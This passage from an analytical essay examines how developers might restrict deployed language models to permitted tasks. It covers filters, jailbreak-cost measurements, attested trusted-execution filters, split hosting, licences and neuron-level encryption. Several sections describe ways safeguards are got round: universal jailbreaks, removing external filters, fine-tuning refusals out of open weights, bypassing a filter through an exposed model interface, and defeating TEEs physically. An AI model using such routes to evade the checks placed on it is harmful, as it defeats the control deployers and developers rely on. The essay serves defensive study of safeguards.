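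The last assumption is the hardest to accept for a deployed bot. The proof constructs a special model to satisfy it, and the 2025 version calls that model's behaviour contrived. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body may have to filter models it can't inspect, so its filter should work for every possible model and a single counterexample is enough. That is a fair point about a regulator, but the insurer needs a filter for only one model, which presumably wasn't built to solve hidden puzzles.

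The 2025 version also contains results against much stronger filters, namely any that run in polynomial time (roughly, any practical filter). These results assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by using a private key that matches a public one, which would be a more serious problem for a deployer than unauthorised coding help.

Ball and colleagues prove that an output filter can fail even when it has more computing power than the model. The result assumes that an answer's harm is extremely hard to recognise, as in their example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Off-task answers are often easy to recognise, for example when an insurance bot writes a program.

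The paper concludes that external filters can't achieve safety. Its theorems support this if "safety" means a guarantee for every possible model, but they don't show that a filter will often fail on a given model, and they don't cover probes.

### How hard hosted filters are to evade

Measured results are more encouraging than the theorems. The UK AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work across a range of forbidden requests, in two leading systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, an expert took ten minutes to find one in the first system and more than seven hours in the second. The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, including real-time monitoring, and to fixing known weaknesses faster. It had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

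*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to find an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI tested four models with several hundred thousand prompts, which its software assembled from known types of attack. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every field tested, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed for under $300. The testers found no such attack on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

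These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. With expert help, the number of successful attacks on some models rose about tenfold. The results for Claude and GPT are consistent with the institute's, because FAR.AI's software recombined known methods while the institute's experts could invent new ones. Layered hosted systems have clearly become harder to break, but worst-case robustness, meaning resistance to the best attack anyone could devise, remains an unsolved problem.

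The best results are also for the dangers developers work hardest to prevent. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that attacks took five hours to develop for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who works at the institute, attributes the gains to investment in engineering. More capable models were barely more robust. A restaurant is unlikely to spend as much on stopping its chatbot from writing Python as Anthropic spends on stopping its models from helping with weapons research. Ten minutes is therefore probably the better estimate of how long it takes to develop an attack on an ordinary task filter.

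### Making abuse unprofitable

A filter that delays users by ten minutes may be enough for a shop, because free coding help isn't worth much to them. Suppose each attempt takes a user an amount *c* of time and trouble and succeeds with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, a success takes *c*/*p* on average, and the user has no reason to continue if that exceeds the value of the success. If a filter catches 90% of attempts, the user needs ten per success on average. At half a minute each, that is five minutes for a program that a cheap coding assistant would write immediately.

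But attempts often aren't independent. Once someone finds wording that works, *p* may be close to 1 for every later request, including requests from anyone else who learns the wording. Wright reports that the developer behind the Chipotle tool gave others a playbook for doing the same with other chatbots. The shop therefore has to notice repeated abuse and close the gap in its filter, or make each success less useful.

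A limit on the length of each answer does the latter. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a column about service bots that write code, mentions such limits but suggests that a company might do best to ignore the abuse and focus on its customers. That seems reasonable as long as the abuse costs the company little.

Amer and colleagues give a formula that can help a deployer decide how much evasion to tolerate. If a share *α* of uses comes from adversaries, each of whom succeeds with probability *σ* and causes a loss of at least *λ*, the expected loss per use is at least *ασλ*. With invented figures of 10,000 messages a day, 1% of them adversarial, a 10% success rate and a loss of five cents per success, the shop loses about 50 cents a day. If each success instead produced medical advice with an expected liability of $5,000, the expected loss with the same filter would be $50,000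 a day. The insurer might tolerate some free code but still need pre-written answers for anything that resembles a medical question.

A requirement that a bot must never go off task is hard to test, because no number of refusals can confirm it. Amer and colleagues recommend specifying a tolerated error rate instead, along with the expected use and adversary. The shop might require that customers who spend ten minutes trying to get useful code succeed no more than one time in ten. A tester could check that in an afternoon and repeat the check whenever the model or filter changes.

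## Why a local deployer can remove the filter

In all the evasion tests, the testers could not switch off the filters. A deployer who has the weights doesn't need to evade a filter, because the model can run without one.

### Two separate programs

The model calculates its answer from the prompt and the weights, without using the external filter. A deployer who has the weights can therefore run the model without the filter. The model then also answers prompts that the filter would have blocked, and the quality of its other answers does not change.

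Suppose a hospital is allowed to use a model for diagnosis but not for programming. If the developer supplies a filter that refuses programming requests and the hospital doesn't run it, the model writes code as well as it did before the filter was added.

Making a filter more accurate doesn't stop a local deployer from removing it. Raising a filter's recall from 90% to 99% cuts the share of forbidden requests that get through from 10% to 1%, but only while the filter is running. If a hospital runs the model locally without the filter, every forbidden request gets through, whatever the filter's recall.

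Evading a filter is also less reliable than removing it. A user who evades a hosted filter has to find wording that gets past it, and the operator may later update the filter to block that wording. A local deployer who leaves the filter out can send any request without rewording it, and the developer can't restore the filter afterwards.

The deployer can also leave out a probe, because the model doesn't use the probe's score. The model would still compute the activations that the probe reads, but the deployer's software wouldn't calculate a score from them. A developer could instead keep the filter on its own server and ask the hospital to send every exchange there for checking. But the hospital's software would send the exchanges, so the hospital could stop sending them unless the model also needed something from that server to run.

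Even a hospital with no interest in programming has reasons to remove the filter. Filters add to the cost of running the model and wrongly block some permitted requests. Doctors whose proper medical questions keep being blocked will probably ask the hospital to remove it.

### What a developer gives up with the weights

Shevlane (2022) made an early version of this argument in *Structured Access*, while arguing for keeping models in the cloud. Under structured access, people can use a model while its developer controls how they interact with it. For example, approved customers could use OpenAI's GPT-3 only over a network.

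Shevlane describes two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use a model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent users from escaping those limits by altering the model or building their own version. An output filter is a use control. For local deployment, Shevlane suggests a filter that uses a second model to classify a language model's outputs and block certain kinds of statement. But a user with a local copy can remove safety features from the code, so the filter's security depends on the modification controls.

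The weights are both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool they can use. Shevlane argues that a developer who shares the information can't choose how people use it. Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were often offensive, without the last piece of code needed to produce text from it. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. Withholding code is roughly the opposite of adding a filter, but it fails for a similar reason, since users can replace the software around the weights.

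Handing over the weights also costs the developer several controls that a cloud operator has:

- The developer can't directly monitor what people do with a local copy, so it can't find and cut off those who break the rules.
- It can't withdraw a capability that later turns out to be dangerous. A licence key that expires could help in theory, but Shevlane expects it to be less secure than control through the cloud.
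- It has less power to choose its users. In the cloud, a developer that objects to medical diagnosis can vet customers and turn away those who want it. With local software it can choose the first recipients, but they may pass copies on.

GPT-3's customers could build single-purpose bots, such as one that answered only mathematics questions, by putting examples in the prompt. Shevlane points out that OpenAI could in theory notice if a customer later made such a bot more open-ended. A local deployer can make the same change without anyone outside knowing.

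Shevlane calls structured access for local models "an uphill struggle" but doesn't dismiss it, because some systems have to run locally. A self-driving car, for instance, can't depend on a good internet connection. The chapter reports no experiments and its examples are old, but its argument about filters depends only on who controls the computer, so it still applies to newer models.

### The evidence for easy removal

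In the SecNeuron paper, Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that deployers can easily bypass or remove input and output detection in an environment they control, though they accept that it could be an efficient way to customise a model's tasks. The only source they cite for this claim is a blog post criticising academics for publishing slightly better jailbreaks that teach the field little. The post reports no test of removing a filter from a local model. It does attribute recent gains in robustness mostly to closed systems with many components, which fits the argument but concerns hosted models.

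The citation therefore gives the claim about removal almost no support, but the claim is still right because it follows from the design of the system. An experiment to test it would consist of running a model without its filter and finding that the model answers.

Bypassing a running filter is different from removing it, and the claim that bypassing is easy does need evidence. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, which were on hosted systems, the time needed to find an attack varied widely. A local deployer would have some advantages over the institute's testers, such as unlimited attempts and no account to lose, but has little reason to bypass a filter it can leave out.

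How hard the filter is to remove also depends on how the developer packages the software. If the filter is a separate download, the deployer has nothing to remove. If the developer compiles the filter and the model into one program, the deployer has to take that program apart. Shevlane suggests compiling as a possible defence, but warns that a motivated attacker might still recover the model. Neither Shevlane nor Wang and colleagues measured how long this would take. The claim that filters are "easily" removed is therefore safe for filters that come separately, but a guess for more elaborate packages.

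Other researchers have made the same point without testing it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that moderation, monitoring and access controls are "inapplicable once the weights are open". Stephen Casper, who works on AI safeguards at MIT, said in a talk that external safeguards on open-weight models "can be trivially disabled" (*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*).

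### Filters offered as an option

Developers' own documents are more direct evidence that deployers have to add the filter themselves. Meta releases the weights of its Llama models alongside several protective programs, including Llama Guard. According to Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, developers "should deploy" these protections with the model. Meta's demonstration software includes them by default, but a company that takes only the weights starts without a filter. Another passage of Meta's model card, which the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas reproduces, warns that such models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation", but the model still works if the deployer ignores this safety advice.

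Llama Guard 4 is also separate from the models it filters. Meta made it by cutting down a copy of Llama 4 Scout and training the result as a classifier. According to Meta, it can check inputs, outputs or both. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states that it also works with the older Llama 3 models and can replace most earlier versions of Llama Guard. A deployer who can swap one filter for another can also run the model without one.

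OpenAI's gpt-oss is a family of open-weight models. According to the *gpt-oss model card*, some companies will have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted models, and OpenAI can neither add protections nor revoke access after release. For companies that want a filter, OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves it to developers to decide "how, if at all," to use the verdicts.

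An earlier example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights became public in 2022. It came with a separate safety checker that examined finished pictures for sexual content. The generator did not need the checker to make a picture, so people could run it without one.

These documents show that filters are optional, but not how many deployers skip them. The closest thing to a survey is SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a project with the internet-scanning company Censys. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosted models. At least 201 used a standard system prompt that told the model to drop its guardrails.

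That is only about one server in 870, and it is a minimum, since the researchers could count only prompts that the servers revealed. The figure also does not measure external filters, because a system prompt may not show whether a server has one. The scan missed every private server, which should include any run by a hospital.

The lack of a direct count isn't surprising, because Meta already releases Llama's weights without Llama Guard, so nobody has to publish a version that leaves it out. By contrast, removing a refusal that the developer trained into the model means producing new weights, which people often share publicly, where researchers can count them.

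### Refusals trained into the weights

Most developers train their open models to refuse harmful requests. A deployer gets these refusals with the download, without doing anything, whereas an external filter is absent until someone installs it. Removing the refusals means changing the weights, which takes some knowledge and computing time and can make the model worse at other things.

Many people do this. In the late-2025 talk, Casper said that a search for two common labels on Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site, found about 7,000 models altered to have no safeguards. This search misses altered models that have neither label, and it may count copies of the same model separately.

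*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on the same site, or about 1.7%. The number created per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had marked only about a sixth of these models as unsuitable for all audiences.

The newest count separates original work from copies. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and lists 12,360 repositories, or project pages, on Hugging Face:

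| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |

About two thirds of the entries are copies, so the larger totals call for caution. The three counts also use different methods and periods, so they can't be combined into a trend. But within its own data, 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original altered models a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards. The copies also matter, because they stay available on other accounts and sites after someone takes down the original.

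10a Labs defines these alterations as changes to refusals in the weights and excludes external filters. The counts show that many people will remove a safeguard that is harder to remove than a filter, and that many others can then download the altered model instead of altering one themselves, but they don't measure how often deployers remove filters.

Researchers have tried to make trained-in safeguards more durable, meaning that an adversary can't remove them by changing the weights, or can do so only with much more effort. Qi and colleagues re-examined two of these attempts, both on small Llama models:

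- **RepNoise** scrambles the model's internal representations of harmful material. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after retraining on as many as 10,000 harmful examples.
- **TAR** suppresses knowledge related to weapons and then trains the model to resist its recovery. Its designers reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of retraining, in tests with 28 different attacks.

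For RepNoise, Qi and colleagues used the designers' own model, code and data, and changed only the order of the retraining examples, which they randomized. They ran each attack five times, and in two settings the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as the original Llama model. Random variation was also enough to defeat TAR in some runs. The original results were reproducible, but the tests behind them didn't allow for this variation. Other small changes, such as a different format for the test questions, could also make the safeguards look much weaker.

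An adversary can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so a defence's worst result in five runs is a better measure of its security than the average. Qi and colleagues want claims about models to be as specific and testable as the ratings given to safes. One common rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. Qi and colleagues examined only two methods, and they accept that such safeguards may still raise an adversary's costs. In Casper's later assessment, the best methods applied after a model's main training usually resisted only a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, or a couple of hundred at most.

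Both safeguards concern dangerous content, and a developer who wants to restrict ordinary tasks would face further difficulties. The fine-tuned refusals in Yunis and colleagues' scoping study were not designed to survive retraining. A hospital with the weights of such a model could presumably train it to write code again, using examples of harmless programs.

Trained-in refusals work better than external filters with deployers who are merely careless. Qi and colleagues distinguish the average user, who might weaken a safeguard by accident, from an adversary who sets out to remove it. A refusal in the weights will restrain many average users because they have to do something to lose it, whereas an external filter restrains them only if they install it.

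### When a local filter still works

The hospital may want to restrict how its staff use the model. Suppose it runs the model on its own server and gives doctors a web page for diagnostic questions. The software behind the page filters each message before it reaches the model. A doctor who asks for a Python program gets a refusal and can't edit the software, much like a cloud customer. It is therefore too strong to call filters "inapplicable" to open-weight models, since the hospital can impose one on its staff even though the developer can't force the hospital to run one.

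Suitable filters already exist, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI says is meant to run on infrastructure the deployer controls and apply a policy the deployer writes. The hospital could describe the diagnostic questions it permits without first collecting thousands of examples. OpenAI recommends this approach when careful judgement matters more than speed. If the hospital needs a faster filter, it could use small classifiers like Chua and colleagues'.

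Since the hospital has the model's weights, it can also add a probe, which a company that rents a model over a network normally can't do. The classifiers should make the same mistakes on the same messages wherever they run, so a local filter needs the same testing on real questions as a hosted one.

The filter restricts staff only if they have no other route to the model. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) reports that Ollama's interface has no built-in check on who is using it. If the interface is reachable from a public network, anyone who finds it can send prompts directly to the model and add or delete models. The same would be true on a hospital's internal network. If the filter sits behind the web page and every computer in the building can reach the model's own interface, a doctor with some technical knowledge can avoid the filter without removing it.

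This kind of exposure is common. The SentinelLABS scan found 175,108 servers, though many were visible only briefly. The researchers saw 36% of them exactly once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of all sightings. Some owners may have wanted to offer a public service. A hospital can prevent such exposure with ordinary network security. It has to ensure that only the software with the filter can reach the model, and that this software can identify which member of staff is asking.

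Whoever administers the server can still switch the filter off. The hospital can limit how many people have this access and record what they change, as it presumably does for patient records. A person who runs a model alone on a laptop is both deployer and user and can remove the filter at will, so it serves at most as a reminder.

Even a well-protected filter covers only the hospital's own system. A doctor who wants a program can run another open model at home. About 41% of the altered models in the 10a Labs data have between three and eight billion parameters, a size that suits laptops and consumer graphics cards. The filter still keeps such work off the hospital's hardware and away from its records, which may be all the hospital wants.

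### How good local models have become

Being able to remove a filter matters little if the model behind it isn't very useful. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated the age of the closed models that the best open models can match. Raschka took each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale, and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it.

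On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, with a score of 337. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had matched Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag depends partly on the date of the comparison. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day each day since. Averages over a longer period are steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both estimates leave out unreleased closed models, so the true lag is probably larger.

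The gap hasn't clearly narrowed in the past two years. By Raschka's measure, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. But the models available to local deployers have become more capable. In 2024, a model three months behind was a fairly limited assistant, while today such a model can do long programming jobs.

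Programming, the task the hospital was supposed to do without, is among the tasks open models now do best. Amazon (2026) reports that on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the open models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo scored 77.9 and 74.2, ahead of OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra at 71.2. On software tasks from Amazon's own business, which Amazon kept out of Ergo's training data, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.8, well ahead of Ergo at 65.4 and Kimi at 58.6. It also led by a wide margin on a test of scientific work. So even if open models lag by three months on average, they can be much further behind on some tasks and not behind at all on others.

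Hardware limits who can do this. Raschka's gallery of models lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, far too many for a laptop. The most common model size on the servers in the SentinelLABS scan was between 8 and 14 billion. The three-month estimate therefore applies mainly to organisations that can buy or rent data-centre machines. A large hospital group could do that, and is also the kind of customer a developer might want to restrict by licence.

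Amazon advertises Ergo by saying that customers see open weights as a way to be "in control of their AI", whether they run the model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. A company that offers customers this much control can recommend a filter, but it can't make them use it.

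## Binding the filter to the model with hardware, split hosting or contracts

A developer that can't make the hospital run a separate filter can try to make the model unusable without one. The main technical proposal relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor meant to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing its contents. The developer puts the filter and the model in the same TEE and withholds the key that decrypts the weights until it has proof that the filter is there.

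### A key that depends on the filter

Suppose the developer wants the hospital to use its model only for diagnosis. It could deliver the model like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the hospital the file.
2. The hospital loads the developer's software, which includes the filter, into a TEE. The hardware computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software that changes if anyone alters the code.
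3. The TEE creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement and the public key. Sending such a report to a distant party is called remote attestation.
4. The developer's server checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the measurement matches the approved software. If so, it locks the key to the weights with the TEE's public key and sends it.
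5. The software decrypts the weights inside the TEE and passes every prompt and answer through the filter.

If the hospital deletes the filter, the measurement changes, the server refuses to send the key, and the weights stay unreadable.

Researchers have built most of these steps for other purposes. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses steps 3 and 4 to let an auditor run safety tests on a private model. The developer checks the attestation, then encrypts its model so that only that TEE can decrypt it. *EigenAI* (2026) divides a decryption key among several servers, each of which releases its share only to a TEE running approved software. The servers also check that each attestation report is fresh, so that nobody can reuse an old one.

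Encrypting the file isn't enough by itself. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a format for encrypted weights in which a remote server can check a user's permissions before it provides the key. Someone who copies the file without the key can't use it. But an authorised user can decrypt and run the model with ordinary Python software, so the hospital's administrators could presumably copy the decrypted weights from memory. A TEE is meant to prevent this. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that keys built into the chip encrypt all data that leaves the processor, including data in memory, and that some graphics processors now also have this protection.

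The measurement has to cover everything that affects the filter's decisions. The software may load the classifier's weights from a separate file after it starts. If the measurement covered only the program, the hospital could substitute a classifier that accepts every prompt, or raise the threshold until the filter blocked nothing. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a method for a model's weights that should also work for a filter's, in which the measured program computes a fingerprint of the file it has loaded and adds it to the signed report. The developer can trust this second fingerprint because it has already verified the program that computed it.

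### Whether a TEE can prevent misuse

The SecNeuron paper by Wang and colleagues states that TEEs protect a model's parameters while it runs but "cannot prevent abuses". This is true if the TEE contains only the model. The hospital couldn't copy the weights, but it could still send any prompt and get its Python program.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hold the filter as well as the model. It protects the code inside it against changes, so if the only program that can read the weights also runs the filter, every prompt has to pass the filter. Wang and colleagues instead suggest using TEEs to store the keys for their own method of encrypting parts of a model. Enforcing a provider's rules on a user's machine is an older idea. According to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a system called MLCapsule, published in 2021, ran a provider's model in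 an isolated area of the user's device and controlled access to it.

Binding the filter this way means the hospital has to evade it, which is harder than removing it. But the filter still makes mistakes, and the hospital can try as many wordings as it likes. Unless the software reports these attempts, the developer won't know about them and can't improve the filter in response.

The method also works only if the weights have never been released unencrypted. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) lists TEEs among the safeguards that become largely irrelevant once people can run a model independently. A developer could use a TEE for a new closed model, but not for Llama or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

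### Filters with proof that they ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest working system to an attested task filter, built for chatbots and other agents. The system is meant to catch owners of agents who advertise a safety filter but don't run it. The owner runs the agent and an open-source filter inside a TEE, which signs a report covering the filter's code, the user's message and the reply. The user can then check that the filter was in place when the agent produced the reply.

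Jin and colleagues tried altering the filter's code ten times, and the report and the reply 100 times each. The check detected every change. They also measured the delays, using Llama Guard as the filter:

| Step | Without a TEE | With a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.42 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| Writing the reply | 2.05 seconds | 2.83 seconds |
| Producing the signed report | none | 0.10 seconds |

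If the steps run one after another, the user waits about 3.5 seconds instead of 2.5. Individual times varied a lot, so this is a rough estimate. The rented server cost 18.5 times as much, but that was still only 19 cents an hour, compared with one cent.

These figures don't show what it would cost to run a large model inside a TEE, because the agent's model and Llama Guard both ran outside it and were reached over a network. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested this more directly by running complete models inside the TEEs of ordinary processors and graphics chips. It found that ordinary processors with built-in matrix hardware can be more cost-efficient for this than Nvidia's H100 graphics chip with its protection switched on.

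Because Jin and colleagues' system uses an outside model, it also doesn't tie any weights to the filter. An owner who skips the filter can still use the model but can't produce the proof. Requiring the proof is enough when users can refuse an agent that lacks it. A developer who wants to restrict a hospital's use of a model also needs the conditional key.

A valid proof doesn't make the filter accurate. In the same tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as proof of safety. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) says that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity". The measurement confirms which program is running, but somebody still has to establish that the program does what it should. The developer can do this fairly easily for software it wrote itself, but the hospital has to trust that the developer's sealed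 program doesn't send patients' notes elsewhere. The hospital may reasonably ask for the source code and a way to confirm that the code produces the approved program.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the filter lets an agent's owner study it and look for ways past it. Their filter has to be open so that users can verify it. The hospital's developer could publish the surrounding program but keep the classifier's weights encrypted, which would make weaknesses harder to find.

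*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that comes nearer to a task filter, because it refuses by default. It is meant for regulators who want to monitor an AI agent without seeing the model's weights. For each request, the system lists the tools and system operations the job should need and the regulations that apply. A monitor inside the TEE checks each action against the list, blocks anything that doesn't match and records the verdict. Attestation added less than 1% to the running time on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. The system could easily enforce a rule against running code. But a hospital that asks for a program as plain text needs no tools, so a classifier would still have to recognise the request.

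### The hospital has the machine

The main objection to the hardware route is that the hospital physically possesses the computer. Research published in 2025 showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat the protections of several leading TEEs, including attestation.

Most TEE designs don't claim to withstand such an attack. Duddu and colleagues assume that the server's operating system may be hostile, but they exclude physical attacks. Jin and colleagues run their TEE in Amazon's cloud and trust Amazon to measure the code correctly. These assumptions are reasonable when a neutral company holds the machine, but much weaker when the holder is the party that the filter restricts. An attacker also needs to succeed only once, because the decrypted weights will then run without the filter on any suitable computer.

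How much this matters depends on the deployer. A hospital that wants programming help is unlikely to attack its own servers when it could download an open model instead. A criminal group or foreign intelligence service that wants the weights of a leading closed model has far more reason to try. Binding the filter to hardware therefore seems adequate for enforcing an ordinary commercial restriction, but a developer shouldn't rely on it to keep dangerous capabilities from a determined adversary.

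### Closed models on customers' premises

A developer can reduce the risk by having a company it trusts run the hardware in the customer's building. On 2 December 2026, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced that customers could, for the first time, run Claude in their own data centres. The customer supplies space and power, and Amazon installs and operates the computers. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available this way too, and that installation normally takes three to six months once the site is ready.

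The customer reaches Claude through the same Bedrock interface as in the cloud, so the same filters presumably apply. Amazon still administers the filtering software, even though the machines are in the customer's building. For enforcing a filter, this arrangement is much closer to a cloud service than to a local deployment.

It isn't clear that many customers use it yet. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, says the Turkish bank Akbank already runs Claude this way, but Amazon lists the bank only among organisations "looking to" do so.

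Amazon promises that its own staff can't read customers' data on these machines and that model providers have no access to it either. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude on-premises*, found no independent check of the first promise. If both promises hold, the filter can still judge each exchange, but Anthropic can't look through the text for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that thefts of customers' login details are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Anthropic plans to let cloud customers control the storage of the monitoring data, as OpenAI already does. This arrangement should help against a thief who has stolen a bank's credentials, but it would be less convincing if the bank itself were under suspicion, because the bank would control the evidence.

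The arrangement also leaves the customer dependent on Amazon and Anthropic. The machines remain connected to one of Amazon's cloud regions for management, according to Business Quarter. Cornelißen notes that the two companies decide which models are available in each country, and that a customer couldn't keep using the models if they withdrew. An organisation that needs guaranteed access would have to use an open model.

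Google goes further towards offline use. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes Gemini models running on Google-managed hardware attached to the customer's network, where TEEs and remote attestation protect the weights and the prompts. Google also sells an air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reports that the first users include Singapore's Government Technology Agency, which developed the off-topic filter described earlier.

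An air gap makes it harder to keep a filter current, because Google can't watch the traffic or send a better classifier over the network. Someone has to bring each update to the site. A developer that uses a conditional key has to choose how long the key lasts. If the hospital's TEE must fetch a new key every week, the developer can cut the hospital off after a breach, but the model will stop if the connection fails for long. A key that lasts for years would suit a hospital with no connection, but the developer would lose most of its power to withdraw the model.

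### Keeping part of the model

In split hosting, the developer gives the hospital only part of the model and runs the rest itself, so the hospital can't produce an answer alone. The developer can refuse to run its part if a request falls outside the permitted task. This control doesn't depend on the security of any hardware in the hospital.

The part that the developer keeps has to be hard to replace. Microsoft withheld code for DialoGPT, but users could find a substitute online. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) proposes a better division in a system called Talaria. The provider keeps all the learned weights, and a protected virtual machine performs the steps that need no weights, such as normalising the numbers between layers and choosing the next token. Those steps are largely standard and often public, so withholding them would achieve little. The split leaves the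 model's output exactly the same.

Talaria runs in the cloud, where the two parts can be close together. Between a hospital and a distant developer, the delay could be severe. A model needs each token before it can compute the next, so the two sides must exchange data at least once per token. For an answer of *N* tokens with *k* exchanges per token, each taking a time *d*, the added delay is

*D* = *N* × *k* × *d*

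Suppose the answer has 300 tokens and an exchange takes 40 milliseconds. If the developer keeps one block of layers at the end of the model, *k* is 1 and the delay is 12 seconds. If the computation alternates between the two sides at each of 32 layers, as a division like Talaria's might require, *k* is at least 32 and the delay is more than six minutes.

Filtering also conflicts with privacy, because the developer has to know something about a request to decide whether it is permitted. The developer could run a probe on the activations that the hospital sends, but a probe works because activations carry information about the prompt, which may contain a patient's notes. Talaria is designed to hide prompts from the provider. If the provider can't tell whether a request is for diagnosis, the filter would have to run in the protected virtual machine, which again requires a TEE and attestation.

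Split hosting also makes offline use impossible. The hospital would have to buy hardware, accept extra delay and still depend on the developer's server for every answer. For most deployers with a reliable connection, an ordinary cloud service would be simpler.

### Licences and acceptable-use terms

A developer can also hand over the model and forbid some uses by contract. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy that bans, among other things, the unlicensed practice of medicine. Meta may end the licence after a breach, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. OpenAI, by contrast, released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows practically any use.

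Meta's policy mainly lists harmful or illegal activities. It wouldn't stop a hospital from using Meta's models to write harmless software, so a developer that wanted to license a model only for diagnosis would have to negotiate that restriction itself.

The larger difficulty is finding a breach, because the developer can't monitor a downloaded copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the new owner can adapt the model to another purpose without the developer knowing. If the hospital's programmers use the model on an internal server, the developer will probably learn of it only from an employee or an audit.

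A rough calculation shows how much this weakens a contract. The contract deters a purely self-interested deployer only if *qL* > *g*, where *g* is the deployer's gain from a breach, *q* is the probability that the developer discovers it, and *L* is the deployer's loss if that happens. If unauthorised programming saves the hospital £100,000 a year and the developer has a 2% chance of finding out, the penalty would have to exceed £5 million. Hospitals have lawyers and reputations, and many would keep to the terms without such a threat, but the contract would do little to deter a deployer that intended to break it.

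Attestation could raise *q*. Duddu and colleagues' monitor produces a signed record of each action and verdict, which a regulator can check without trusting the company that ran the model. A developer could require a similar record in the licence. The hospital would send a signed monthly count of permitted and refused requests, without any patient's text, and would breach the contract if the count did not arrive. A sudden rise in refusals could justify an audit, although the count would not reveal requests that the filter had wrongly permitted.

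## Restricting what the weights can do

Hardware, split hosting and contracts are meant to control whether the hospital can get the model to write programs, but they leave the model able to write them. SecNeuron, by Wang and colleagues, proposes restricting the model itself. The developer would deliver a model that is bad at the forbidden task, so that the hospital could remove every filter and try any wording without getting a usable program.

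Specialising a model for one task doesn't restrict it to that task. Wang and colleagues found that CodeLlama, a Llama model with extra training on code, and a small version of GPT-2 made for stories could both still do other tasks. Fine-tuned refusals and Circuit Breakers, which Yunis and colleagues tried for scoping, change the weights, but the developer would have to produce and send a new version whenever a customer's permissions changed. SecNeuron instead encrypts parts of a single model, so every customer can download the same file and unlock different abilities.

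### How SecNeuron locks a task

A neuron here is one unit in the model's feed-forward layers, which hold most of its weights. Each neuron has its own input and output weights, and its activation is a number for how strongly it responds to a piece of text. Suppose the developer wants to license one model for both health questions and programming. It would proceed as follows:

1. It runs sample texts for each task through the model and records I(t, n), the average size of neuron *n*'s activation on task *t*. It then gives the neuron a score for that task, S = I(t, n) − λ · max I(t′, n), where the maximum covers all the other tasks and λ sets the penalty for being active on them.
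2. For each task, it selects neurons from the highest score downwards until their scores add up to a chosen share of the total.
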